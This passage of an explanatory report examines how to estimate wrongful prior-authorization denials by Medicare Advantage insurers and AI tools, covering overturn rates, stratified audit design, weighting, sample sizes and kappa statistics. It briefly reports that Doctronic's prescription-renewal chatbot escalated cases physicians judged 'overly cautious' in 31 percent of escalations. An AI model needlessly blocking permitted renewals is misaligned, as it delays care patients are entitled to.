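Patients appealed only 18 percent of the nursing-facility denials, and nobody checked the rest, so the 95 percent overturn rate does not show what share of all denials were wrong. According to Healthcare Dive, HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, but said it could not tell from its data whether denials were inappropriate.

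It is still possible to calculate the lowest and highest shares that fit the counts. Suppose at first that every overturned denial was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right. Let a be the share of denials that patients appealed, v the share of those appeals that succeeded, and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The wrongful share of all denials is then

W = a × v + (1 − a) × u

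If every unappealed denial was right, u is zero and W is 0.18 × 0.95, or 17.1 percent. If every unappealed denial was wrong, u is one and W is 99.1 percent. Since insurers denied 12 percent of requests, between about 2.1 and 11.9 percent of all requests ended in a wrongful denial. (The unrounded counts put the upper figure at 12.2 percent.)

The range is wide because few people appealed. Its width is always 1 − a, here 82 percentage points, whatever the overturn rate. If insurers had overturned every appealed denial, the range would have been 18 to 100 percent, which is hardly more informative.

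The same calculation for the other two kinds of facility gives an unexpected result.

| | Wrongful share of denials | Wrongful denials as a share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 17.1–99.1% | 2.1–11.9% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 13.3–82.3% | 7.2–44.5% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 13.0–77.0% | 8.4–50.0% |

Long-term acute care hospitals have the lowest overturn rate of the three, 36 percent, but the minimum share of requests wrongly denied is four times as high as for nursing facilities. Insurers denied far more of the hospital requests, and patients appealed twice as often. Ranking the three by overturn rate may therefore wrongly identify nursing-facility patients as having the worst problem.

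The 95 percent figure applies to all nursing-facility denials only if the unappealed ones were wrong just as often. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the share of all denials that were wrong is lower. For example, if unappealed denials were wrong half as often as appealed ones, that share would be 56 percent.

On the other hand, whether someone appeals may depend mostly on their time and energy. In an interview for *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), health-policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline are poorly placed to appeal. Their relatives may have to take over during a medical crisis. If so, many people who did not appeal may have had cases as strong as those that won. The counts cannot show whether they did, but a fresh review of a random sample of unappealed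 denials could.

### Reversals that do not mark an error

The lower bounds also depend on the assumption that every reversal corrects a mistake. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, disputes this, saying that doctors' offices often supply information on appeal that was missing from the original request. For example, a reviewer may correctly refuse a request because it lacks a therapist's assessment, then correctly approve it when the assessment arrives.

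Let r be the share of reversals in which the denial was wrong on the documents the insurer had at the time. The formula becomes

W = a × v × r + (1 − a) × u

If half of the nursing-facility reversals were due to new documents, between about 9 and 91 percent of denials could have been wrong. If all of them were, which is the assumption most favorable to insurers, the range would be zero to 82 percent, and the counts would be consistent with no wrongful denials.

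That assumption is about the reviewer's conduct, but a patient may care more about whether she was entitled to the stay. According to the senators' letter, HHS OIG describes each overturned denial as a case where a patient had to appeal for services that were "medically necessary and covered by Medicare". That can be true even if the first request lacked a document. LeadingAge reports that appeal decisions took six days on average and that 17 percent took ten days or more. Most of these patients were presumably waiting in the hospital. When a document was missing, the insurer might have avoided much of the wait by telephoning the hospital for it.

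An insurer may also overturn a denial without accepting that it was wrong. If it upholds the denial, the case goes to the independent reviewer, and KFF explains that losing there can harm the plan's star rating, a quality score that Medicare publishes. Conceding also costs the insurer little when few patients appeal.

UnitedHealth received 42 percent of the nursing-facility appeals, about 1,030, and overturned its denials in 99.7 percent of them, upholding only about three. Missing documents could explain that result only if almost every appeal included a decisive new document. It seems at least as likely that the company routinely conceded appeals or that its first reviews were poor. However, UnitedHealth does not fully explain the high overturn rate overall, because the rate for the other 18 companies was still about 91 percent.

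At the next level of appeal, independent reviewers decided only 3 percent of cases in the patient's favor in 2022, according to the Commonwealth Fund. This is what we would expect if insurers conceded the cases they were likely to lose and fought the rest. It is also weak evidence against the idea that insurers drop thousands of sound denials because they fear the independent reviewer, who usually agrees with them. But most of these appeals concerned other services, such as office visits, dental care and laboratory tests, and patients did better than average in disputes about nursing-home care.

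### The insurers' reply

In *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*, Becker's reports AHIP's complaint that the counts combine medical refusals with administrative ones, such as those for out-of-network providers or services the plan excludes. The criticism is fair, because the data don't include the reasons for refusals, so an analyst can't remove the administrative ones.

The criticism explains the reversals less well. A doctor usually cannot get an excluded service or an out-of-network provider covered by sending another document. Missing paperwork is the most plausible administrative explanation, but it does not easily fit all the figures. Humana overturned 14 percent of appealed rehabilitation denials, while Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan overturned 86 percent. For paperwork to explain this gap, hospitals would have to send much less complete requests to one insurer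 than to the other, or the two insurers would have to treat incomplete requests very differently. Missing paperwork also does not account for insurers' stated reasons for refusing nursing-home residents, which were about the patients' care.

AHIP also cites a 2018 report in which HHS OIG estimated from a sample that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary. This is good reason to expect that some rehabilitation denials are correct, and insurers did uphold 57 percent of those that were appealed. But it does little to justify the nursing-facility denials that insurers themselves reversed.

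Another objection is that the data are old. The Better Medicare Alliance, which represents Medicare Advantage plans, says insurers have since eliminated about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15 percent of those in Medicare Advantage. Removing a requirement spares patients a possible denial but does not change how insurers judge the remaining requests. In 2026, nearly all Medicare Advantage members are still in plans that require approval for nursing-facility stays.

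Finally, AHIP points to better health outcomes. In an analysis it commissioned from the data firm Inovalon, Medicare Advantage members had 71 percent fewer preventable hospitalizations than comparable people in traditional Medicare. Even if that comparison is sound, we cannot tell from an average across all members what happened to the few whose requests insurers denied.

Yaver suggests requiring insurers to give a reason for every reversal. The reasons would distinguish mistakes in the original review from billing errors and changes in the patient's condition. An analyst could then estimate r instead of guessing it, although u would remain unknown.

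### The "90 percent error rate" in the Lokken case

The plaintiffs in the Lokken case allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a federal judge reversed. Because this is an overturn rate, it has the same weaknesses as HHS OIG's 95 percent figure, and it has further problems as a measure of a prediction tool.

In an invented example, a tool projects the length of 1,000 nursing-facility stays. The insurer stops paying close to the projected date in 200 cases, 40 of those patients appeal, and 36 win, so the overturn rate is 90 percent. If every appeal was decided correctly, the insurer wrongly stopped paying in 36 to 196 of the 200 cases. That is 18 to 98 percent of those cases, or 3.6 to 19.6 percent of all 1,000 projections. The other 800 projections may also have been too long or too short, but the appeals provide no evidence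 about them.

A reversal also concerns the insurer's decision, which may have had little to do with the tool's projection. UnitedHealth says its physicians decide without relying on nH Predict, while the plaintiffs believe the physicians copied its projections. Reversals could therefore reflect errors by the physicians alone or by both the physicians and the tool, and the overturn rate would be the same in either case. A patient's condition can also worsen after a denial, so a judge who restores coverage months later may know things that nobody could have predicted on the day of the denial.

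The plaintiffs may well be right that 90 percent of the denials were wrong, since that figure lies inside the range. But they need other evidence to show it, such as the projections and medical files of patients who never appealed.

HHS OIG found that insurers overturned 97 percent of naviHealth's appealed denials of admission requests. LeadingAge treats this as a measure of how often naviHealth's algorithm or AI tools are wrong, but nH Predict projects how long a patient will stay, and UnitedHealth denies that it decides admissions at all. LeadingAge itself notes that facilities must send an average of two to four more requests to continue each stay, and that HHS OIG did not count these. The reviews therefore omit cases like Carol Clemens's, in which the insurer approved a stay and then ended it.

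### Denied payment claims in 2019

"Overturn rate" also has more than one definition. *Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) defines it as the share of all denied claims, appealed or not, that the insurer eventually paid, and calls the share of appeals that succeed the "win rate". By these definitions, HHS OIG's 95 percent is a win rate, and the overturn rate for nursing-facility denials is 17.1 percent.

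Weinreb and Landon examined 234 million claims from 2019, worth $34.2 billion at Medicare prices. A claim is a request for payment that a doctor or hospital normally sends after providing care. The data cover private Medicare Advantage plans, commercial insurance and Medicaid plans, which serve people with low incomes. The researchers weighted each claim by Medicare's price for it so that expensive services would have more influence on the results.

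| Service | Insurance | First denied | Denials eventually paid | Finally denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, such as doctors' fees | Medicare Advantage | 10.5% | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| | Commercial | 7.8% | 46.4% | 4.2% |
| | Medicaid | 15.1% | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| Inpatient | Medicare Advantage | 20.0% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
| | Commercial | 14.9% | 72.8% | 4.1% |
| | Medicaid | 14.4% | 65.1% | 5.0% |
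| Outpatient | Medicare Advantage | 16.5% | 63.6% | 6.0% |
| | Commercial | 12.6% | 52.8% | 5.9% |
| | Medicaid | 12.7% | 48.7% | 6.5% |

Ranking insurers by initial denials alone can be misleading. Medicare Advantage plans initially denied more professional claims than commercial insurers did, but reversed so many that their final denial rate was slightly lower. For inpatient care, they denied more claims at first and reversed fewer, which widened the gap and left their final denial rate at about twice the commercial rate.

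Medicare Advantage plans eventually paid around 60 percent of the claims they had denied, but reversed 17 percent of nursing-facility denials. This difference doesn't mean that payment denials were less justified. A hospital with an unpaid bill has already done the work and may have staff who resubmit claims every day, while a patient waiting to leave the hospital may go home or accept different care before an appeal is over. The researchers also counted every resubmission of a denied claim as an appeal, which would include simple corrections.

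The ability to appeal also appears to affect who gets a reversal. Safety-net hospitals, which treat large shares of low-income patients, eventually received payment for 64.0 percent of denied inpatient claims, compared with 70.7 percent for other hospitals. Weinreb and Landon suggest that safety-net hospitals may have less money for billing staff and appeals. They also consider weaker bargaining power, complications in patients' coverage, and differences in billing or medical practice. They could not choose among these explanations because the data did not include reasons for denials.

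The study is useful for comparing types of insurance, but it can't serve as a baseline for nH Predict. It excludes nursing facilities and other post-acute care, predates most of the recent disputes over AI, and doesn't identify which claims software assessed.

### The first three months of WISeR

AI is an official part of the process in WISeR, unlike in the programs above, and some early figures are public. EFF obtained a weekly status report dated March 30, 2026, with decision totals for two of the six companies. Together, the two had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months. One of them, Virtix, had denied more requests than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance.

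The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, an advocacy group that wants to end the pilot, reports that one contractor approved 47 percent of the requests it decided in Washington State through March 30. The contractor is presumably Virtix, and the date suggests that the figure comes from the same status report, in which case the two findings are not independent. We can't calculate a denial rate from the 20,000 figure because EFF's summary does not give the number of requests that the two companies received.

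A denial rate above half is still striking, given that Medicare Advantage insurers deny less than 8 percent of requests overall. But CMS chose the WISeR services because it thought they were prone to waste, so even careful reviewers would probably deny more requests. The totals may also count resubmitted requests more than once, and they leave out requests still waiting for an answer. EFF found one that had waited 83 days.

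PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites a report by the Washington Post's WP Intelligence service that about 62 percent of requests in Texas are approved on the first submission. The share rises to 84 percent after physicians at Cohere Health, which runs the Texas program, review the requests.

Out of every 100 requests, then, 38 are not approved at first, and physicians go on to approve 22 of those, leaving 16 unapproved. If the software had recommended refusing all 38, the conditional override rate would be 16 out of 38, or 42 percent. That is about half the rate in the earlier invented example, and it would mean that Cohere's physicians rejected the software's recommendation more often than they followed it.

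The software may instead have set some of the 38 aside because they were incomplete or unclear, without recommending refusal. Physicians may then have approved them after receiving another document or talking to the patient's doctor. In that case, the increase from 62 to 84 percent would partly reflect missing paperwork. An analyst would need the software's output for each of the 38 and the reason for each later approval to tell which happened.

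The state figures are not a sound basis for ranking the companies' software. Washington's 47 percent and Texas's 84 percent may come from different stages of the process, and Ohio's early approvals would be inflated if Innovaccer approved everything automatically, as it told CMS it would.

### Attributing denials to software

When the expert recommendation is always "approve", every override is a denial, so the override rate cannot exceed the denial rate. For naviHealth's nursing-facility requests, the override rate was therefore at most 14 percent. It could have been as low as zero, because reviewers could have reached all of those denials without software.

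The three-point gap between naviHealth and in-house reviewers may not measure the effect of naviHealth's algorithm, because in-house reviewers may also use software. The Senate's earlier investigation found that UnitedHealthcare and CVS had developed their own predictive tools, so the 11 percent in-house rate may include denials that those tools influenced. The software's true effect could be larger or smaller than three points, or even negative if naviHealth's rules are stricter for other reasons.

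UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The timing makes naviHealth an obvious possible cause, but the purchase brought in new staff and procedures as well as an algorithm, and any of these could have raised the rate.

The counts best support conclusions about scale and consistency. In June 2024, these insurers denied about 13,500 requests for nursing-facility care, and nobody appealed about 11,000 of those denials. Approval rates also differed between the companies that reviewed the requests, and they differed widely for the most expensive care. These findings are good reasons to investigate particular insurers and contractors, even without knowing whether they used AI.

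HHS OIG has started such an investigation. The office will review medical records for a sample of cases to determine how many denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, according to its project page, *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024, since updated). If the sample includes enough unappealed denials, the review could replace the range of 17 to 99 percent with an estimate. The review will not show which denials software produced unless the investigators also collect the software's output for each case.

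## Audits in which experts review a sample of cases

A re-review audit covers both appealed and unappealed denials. An auditor draws cases at random, and independent experts judge each one afresh. A few hundred cases can be enough for an estimate accurate to within a few percentage points.

### The inspector general's audit of 2019 denials

The most useful worked example is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It is the source of the finding, mentioned earlier, that insurers should have approved 13 percent of the requests they denied. The office asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies to list every denial they issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019. The lists contained 12,452 denied prior authorization requests and 270,378 denied payment claims, and the office sampled 250 of each.

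The office used a stratified random sample. It sorted the denials into seven groups, called strata, by kind of request and by the number of denials the company had issued, and drew a fixed number from each. Three of the strata were for prior authorization.

| Companies, by volume of denials | Denials issued | Cases sampled | Denials each sampled case represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest | 5,177 | 50 | 104 |
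| Four medium-sized | 4,761 | 80 | 60 |
| Nine smallest | 2,514 | 120 | 21 |

The office took a smaller share of cases from the companies with the most denials to avoid overloading them with file requests. The nine smallest companies, which made only a fifth of the denials, therefore supplied almost half of the sample. The office corrected for this by giving more weight to each case from a large company.

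Coding experts, who specialize in Medicare's coverage and billing rules, first removed 70 cases that did not belong in the study, such as duplicate claims and requests for gym memberships. They read the remaining 430 files and settled 268 without a physician, because the answer depended on matters such as a missed filing deadline. In the other 162, a physician with a suitable specialty read the medical records. If the physician thought the patient did not need the service, the office counted the denial as appropriate. If the physician wanted a second opinion or thought the patient needed the service, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and had to agree. A coding expert then checked whether the request met the other coverage rules.

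| | Prior authorization denials | Payment denials |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible cases reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Share that met the rules | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 8.9–19.3% | 11.7–26.8% |
| Estimated number that week | 1,631 | 28,949 |
| Share that met the rules and that insurers reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

The bottom row shows that insurers had reversed about 343 of the 1,631 denials of prior authorization requests that met the rules, or roughly one in five. An analyst who relied on reversals would miss the rest. In the sample, insurers reversed every such denial that someone appealed, so appeals seem to have worked well for the few patients who used them.

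Many of these denials had one of two causes. Some insurers applied their own clinical criteria, which are not in Medicare's rules. One refused an MRI to a 91-year-old with worsening back pain because the patient had not completed six weeks of treatment. Other insurers asked for documents they did not need or already had. One said it lacked information about a patient's earlier use of Botox for incontinence, although the records were in its file. AHIP's argument that appeals succeed because doctors send missing paperwork does not apply to cases like these. The sample was too small to estimate how common each cause was.

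Traditional Medicare would probably have covered 13 percent of the denied requests, but those denials did not necessarily break a rule. CMS told HHS OIG that insurers may add criteria if these are based on evidence and do not contradict Medicare's. OIG could not tell from CMS's guidance whether some of the denials were allowed.

Staff mistakes or badly programmed claims systems caused most of the wrongful payment denials. At one company, the software selected the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, which made the provider appear to be outside the network.

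The audit cannot be used to calculate an override rate because it did not record automated outputs or sample approvals. It is also old, and the week it sampled ended about three weeks before naviHealth began using nH Predict for UnitedHealth's plans.

The review procedure probably lowered the 13 percent figure somewhat. One physician alone could find a service unnecessary, but a panel had to agree with any finding that it was necessary. Second opinions could therefore easily remove a case from the count of wrongful denials but rarely add one. The reviewers also knew that every case was a denial, and the coding experts read the insurer's reasons. This may have drawn them towards the insurer's view or made them look harder for mistakes, so its effect on the figure is harder to predict.

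### Drawing a sample for an automated system

The sampling frame is the list from which an auditor draws cases. For an insurer's automated system, it should contain every request that one version of the system assessed during a fixed period, including those it approved without human involvement. A request that a doctor resubmitted should appear once, with all the insurer's answers attached.

Auditors will probably have to discard some cases. In the inspector general's sample, 67 of the 250 payment denials were ineligible, compared with three of the prior authorization denials. An auditor who expects to lose 27 percent of cases and needs 272 usable ones has to draw about 372.

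The sampling frame must include approvals because a tool can wrongly approve as well as wrongly deny. Including approvals also makes it possible to hide the decision from reviewers, who would otherwise know that every case was a denial.

The automated output and the final decision together define four strata. Suppose the insurer in the earlier invented example handles 100,000 requests in the same proportions. A simple random sample of 600 would contain about 72 overrides, 12 requests that the reviewer approved against the tool's output, 6 that she denied on her own, and 510 that both she and the tool approved. Six files are too few to estimate an error rate. A stratified sample of the same size could instead include 200 overrides, 100 requests from each of the two small groups, and 200 that both approved.

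An auditor who wants separate results for each contractor or type of service should stratify the sample by these too. But combining four groups with three contractors and three types of service makes 36 strata, and 600 files spread evenly would leave fewer than 17 in each. It is better to choose the few comparisons that matter most.

If an insurer cannot list its tool's output for every request, the auditor can stratify the sample by decision alone, ask for the output in each sampled case, and estimate the override rate. With complete logs, anyone can count the overrides directly, so the experts only have to judge whether the overrides were right.

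### Blind review by two experts

Before the reviewers receive a file, someone else should remove the automated output, the insurer's decision and reasons, and any appeal. Some clues may remain, such as a letter asking the doctor for more documents, which suggests that the insurer was skeptical. The auditor can ask reviewers afterwards to guess the decision and explain their guess, to help show how often such clues revealed it.

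Reviewers should first judge the file as it stood on the day of the decision, to determine whether the insurer made a mistake with the information it had. They should then judge it again with any documents that arrived later, to determine whether the patient was entitled to the care. For denials that the insurer later reversed, the first judgments also give an estimate of r, the share of reversals that corrected a mistake.

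The auditor has to choose the standard before the review starts. A doctor asked about the best care might want an x-ray before an MRI, while Medicare's coverage rule does not require one. Refusing the MRI because there was no x-ray could then be reasonable as a judgment about best care but wrong under the coverage rule. The coverage rule is the fairer test of an insurer, because the insurer has promised to apply it. Best care is a better standard for a hospital's prescribing software. If both standards matter, the reviewers should judge each case against each standard separately.

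Two experts should judge each file independently, with a third to settle disagreements. *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to check an automated judge of computer-aided design programs. The researchers drew a stratified sample of 800 records, and two experts labeled each record blind and independently before reaching a consensus. The researchers then weighted the results by the inverse of each record's chance of selection.

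In a coverage audit, the third expert should also read some of the files the first two agreed on, without knowing which ones they are. Otherwise, as with the inspector general's panel, extra opinions may push the result in only one direction. The auditor should report the first two experts' agreement, usually as kappa.

Adding a second reviewer doubles the cost of each file, and the money might be better spent on reviewing more files. Yang and colleagues studied a similar trade-off between running more checks per program and checking more programs. For one system, raising the number of checks per program from 4 to 16 increased the overall estimation error by 69 percent, because the budget then covered 48 programs instead of 184. For another system, the same change cut the error by 58 percent. For an insurance audit, the best choice depends partly on how often doctors disagree about a file.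 A trial with two reviewers on perhaps 50 files would give a rough estimate of how often they disagree.

### Weights and sample size

If a stratum contains N requests and the auditor draws n of them, each sampled case has a chance of n/N of selection and receives a weight w of N/n. Let y be 1 if the experts find the decision in a case wrong and 0 if they find it right. The estimated error rate is

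p̂ = Σ(w × y) / Σw

where both sums run over all sampled cases. Here are invented results for the sample of 600.

| Tool / insurer | Requests | Sampled | Weight | Found wrong | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse / denied | 12,000 | 200 | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Refuse / approved | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 30 | 600 |
| Approve / denied | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Approve / approved | 85,000 | 200 | 425 | 10 | 4,250 |
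| Total | 100,000 | 600 | | 105 | 7,500 |

The weighted error rate is 7,500 out of 100,000, or 7.5 percent. Without the weights, it would be 105 out of 600, or 17.5 percent, because the sample deliberately overrepresents difficult cases. In this example, the tool and the reviewer were right to overrule the doctor four times out of five. Wrongful approvals (4,850) outnumbered wrongful denials (2,650), which an audit of denials alone could not have revealed.

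The weights also affect precision. The 95 percent margin of error around the 7.5 percent is about 2.7 points. Nearly all of it comes from the 200 requests that both the tool and the insurer approved, because each of them represents 425 others. An auditor who mainly wants the overall error rate should sample more of these requests. An auditor interested mainly in overrides can use the existing 200 override files, which give an error rate of 20 percent with a margin of about 5.5 points.

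The usual formula for the number of files under simple random sampling is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate and d is the margin of error. With an expected rate of 13 percent and a margin of 4 points, n = 1.96² × 0.13 × 0.87 / 0.04², or about 272. This is the number needed for each rate the auditor wants to report. If the aim is to learn what share of overrides were wrong, all 272 files must be overrides. Comparing two contractors takes many more. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 13 and 18 percent, an auditor would need about 820 files from each.

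Unequal weights increase the number as well. A standard approximation multiplies it by

n × Σw² / (Σw)²

This factor is about 1.41 for the inspector general's prior authorization sample. An auditor who used the same pattern of weights and wanted a margin of 4 points would need about 384 files instead of 272. The published interval is consistent with this calculation, since it extends about 5 points on either side on average, compared with 4.2 points for a simple random sample of 247 cases.

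Related cases provide less information than independent ones. If an audit includes five files from each of many sign-off reviewers, a harsh reviewer affects all five of her files. When m files come from each reviewer and the correlation between their results is ρ, the audit needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many files as it would if they were independent. With five files each and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 272 files to about 381. Ignoring the correlation makes the results look more certain than they are. When Yang and colleagues treated related programs as independent, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent under the correct method.

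### Auditing rules instead of cases

After the inspector general found a wrong taxpayer number in a sample, the insurer reported that the same error might have affected 163 other requests. If software applies a fixed rule, experts can review the rule once instead of reading every case.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried this with software for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, the organizations that recover these kidneys normally offer each one to patients in order of priority. Nearly 30 percent of recovered kidneys never reach a patient, partly because they deteriorate during the search for a recipient. An organization may therefore pass over patients higher on the list when a kidney looks hard to place. The researchers built models that recommend when to do so and tested them on past records.

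The models use readable rules to estimate the chance that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. One rule recommends skipping the order for kidneys that have a good overall quality score and whose donors had high creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, but did not die from lack of oxygen. The software uses a rule only if the 99 percent confidence interval for the chance of early acceptance lies entirely above or below a cut-off of two-thirds. At this setting, 113 rules resolved 20,181 of the 21,574 kidneys in the test data. The software deferred the other 1,393. In practice, these could go to human experts, but the study used a more complex model instead.

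Reading 113 rules is less work than reading 20,000 files. The researchers had a software agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6, rather than a clinician, carry out the exploratory audit. The agent chose 20 documents, mostly research papers, and developed its own criteria for judging the rules against them. It recommended keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to physicians for interpretation, and considering the opposite action for eight.

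The agent questioned 51 of the 113 rules, or 45 percent, but if its recommendations are sound, 86.6 percent of the kidneys that the rules resolved would still be eligible for automation. A rule-level audit should report both the share of rules and the share of cases, because a bad rule is a bigger problem when it affects more patients.

The eight suggested reversals are weak evidence that the rules are bad. All of them would keep a kidney in the normal order instead of skipping it, and six concern donors with acute kidney injury. The researchers had told the agent to prioritize reconsidering rules of this type, so its focus on them is hardly an independent discovery. The agent also cited studies suggesting that such kidneys can work well after transplant, but the rules predict whether anyone will accept them quickly, so the studies and the rules can both be right. If surgeons keep turning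 these kidneys down, returning them to the normal order could waste more of them. Pollack and colleagues present the audit as a proof of concept and say it needs a more extensive clinical review.

Even a good rule-level audit cannot detect a wrong number in a patient's record or show whether staff followed the recommendation. It also requires rules that people can read and a company willing to share them. In the Lokken case, the court refused the plaintiffs' request for the rules and source code behind nH Predict. When the rules are available, experts could review all of them and then examine a random sample of the cases that each important rule decided.

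### Physician review of Utah's automated prescription renewals

Physicians can also check an automated system's first decisions before it works alone. Utah began doing this in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the chatbot confirms in a national pharmacy database that the patient has a valid prescription and asks about the patient's medical history. It then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to one of the company's doctors. In the first phase, a physician must approve every renewal before it takes effect.

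Published accounts differ on how many decisions physicians must review. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, describes a first phase of 250 patients, followed by 1,000 patients whose renewals physicians review afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and 10 percent of later ones. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs could leave many drugs with one reviewed case or none.

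Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The system escalated the other 28 percent to a physician. Physicians agreed with 69 percent of these escalations on clinical grounds and called 31 percent "overly cautious".

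If the 69 percent applies to all the escalated cases, physicians disagreed with the system on about 15 of every 100 requests. They would have renewed about 9 that the system did not, and wanted more information before approving 6 that it would have renewed. The system was therefore more cautious than the physicians in most of the disagreements.

The override rate in this phase is zero because the physician makes the final decision. This would change once physicians review renewals only after they are issued. If the rates stayed the same, about 6 of every 100 requests would lead to a renewal that the reviewing physician would question, and by then the patient might already have the drug.

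The 91 percent figure is probably higher than it would be under blind review. The physicians worked for Doctronic and, according to TechTarget, reviewed the system's recommendation instead of forming their own first. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give its size. If it contained 250 requests, the margin of error would be about 4 points.

Doctronic also reports an agreement rate of 97 percent, which calls for more caution. When the first physician wanted more information about a renewal, a second physician reviewed it, and the 97 percent includes every renewal that either of them considered appropriate. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because second physicians did not review the renewals that the first had approved. If a second physician had questioned 5 percent of those, both physicians would have supported only about 86 percent of the recommended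 renewals.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is the right comparison, but the slides give no numbers. If the state compared physicians with each other only on renewals that went to a second reviewer, it measured their agreement on unusually difficult cases.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April. The state declined, noting that a physician was still reviewing every refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board to oppose autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

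Even a flawless first phase could not rule out rare dangers. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent (3 divided by 250, a common approximation for the upper 95 percent confidence limit). Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At 20,000 renewals, a rate of 1.2 percent would mean 240 dangerous ones.

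The first patients may also differ from later ones, and the software may change. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found some of its escalations too cautious. Physicians would then need to review a new random sample, because the 91 percent figure would apply to an older version.

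## Statistical tests for agreement and disagreement

Suppose an auditor randomly selects 400 requests that an insurer's system has assessed. A panel of independent experts judges each request without seeing the system's output. The following results are invented.

| | Panel denies | Panel approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System denies | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| System approves | 12 | 320 | 332 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

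The system and the panel agree on 352 of the 400 requests, or 88 percent. Some of this agreement may be due to chance, since two judges who approve nearly everything would often agree even if neither read the files.

### Agreement beyond chance

Kappa corrects for this. The system approves 83 percent of requests and the panel 89 percent. If their answers were unrelated, both would approve 0.83 × 0.89, or 73.9 percent, and both would deny 0.17 × 0.11, or 1.9 percent. The agreement expected by chance is therefore about 75.7 percent, and

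kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.880 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757) ≈ 0.51

The system and the panel achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when two judges agree less often than chance predicts. With 400 cases, the 95 percent interval for kappa is about 0.39 to 0.63.

Kappa is useful only if both raters sometimes decide against approval, so it would not work for comparing the system with the treating doctors, who recommended approval every time. Observed and expected agreement would both be 83 percent, and kappa would be zero however good or bad the system was.

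It also depends heavily on how often the judges deny requests. The next table keeps the same 48 disagreements and changes only how many of the other 352 requests both judges deny.

| Both deny | Both approve | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 | 176 | 88% | 49.8% | 0.76 |
| 32 | 320 | 88% | 75.7% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 348 | 88% | 86.8% | 0.09 |

When denials are rare, chance alone produces so much agreement on approvals that little agreement beyond chance is possible. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) reports an extreme case. Two groups of people rated chatbot conversations, and on one of several scales, 97.05 percent of their scores were identical. Kappa for that scale was still −0.01 because nearly every conversation got the top score.

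The low kappa in the bottom row reflects a real problem as well as a quirk of the formula. At least one judge would deny 52 of those requests, but both would deny only four. Gwet's AC1, an alternative measure that is less sensitive to rare outcomes, rises slightly from 0.84 for the original audit to 0.86 for the bottom row, even though agreement on denials falls sharply. An auditor can avoid choosing between kappa and AC1 by reporting agreement on each answer separately. Agreement on denials is twice the number of joint denials divided by the sum of the two judges' denials, which for the original audit is 64 out of 112, or 57 percent. The same calculation for approvals gives 93 percent.

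### The kappa between experts

Whether 0.51 is good depends on how well experts agree with one another on the same files. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026) measured agreement both among specialists and between specialists and chatbots. Three lung specialists, working independently, and three chatbots diagnosed 120 patients from the same forms and chest X-rays. The kappa among the specialists was 0.880. The kappa with the diagnosis shared by at least two specialists was 0.581 for ChatGPT-5.2, 0.554 for Microsoft Copilot and 0.393 for Google Gemini. A majority diagnosis is usually steadier than one doctor's, so the comparison, if anything, favors the chatbots.

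The same kappa can mean something different when experts disagree more with each other. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) had two independent clinicians judge whether 50 chatbot answers dealt properly with gaps in a patient's question. The clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.47. Four AI judges had kappas between 0.26 and 0.55 with the stricter clinician, so the best of them agreed with that clinician about as well as the other clinician did.

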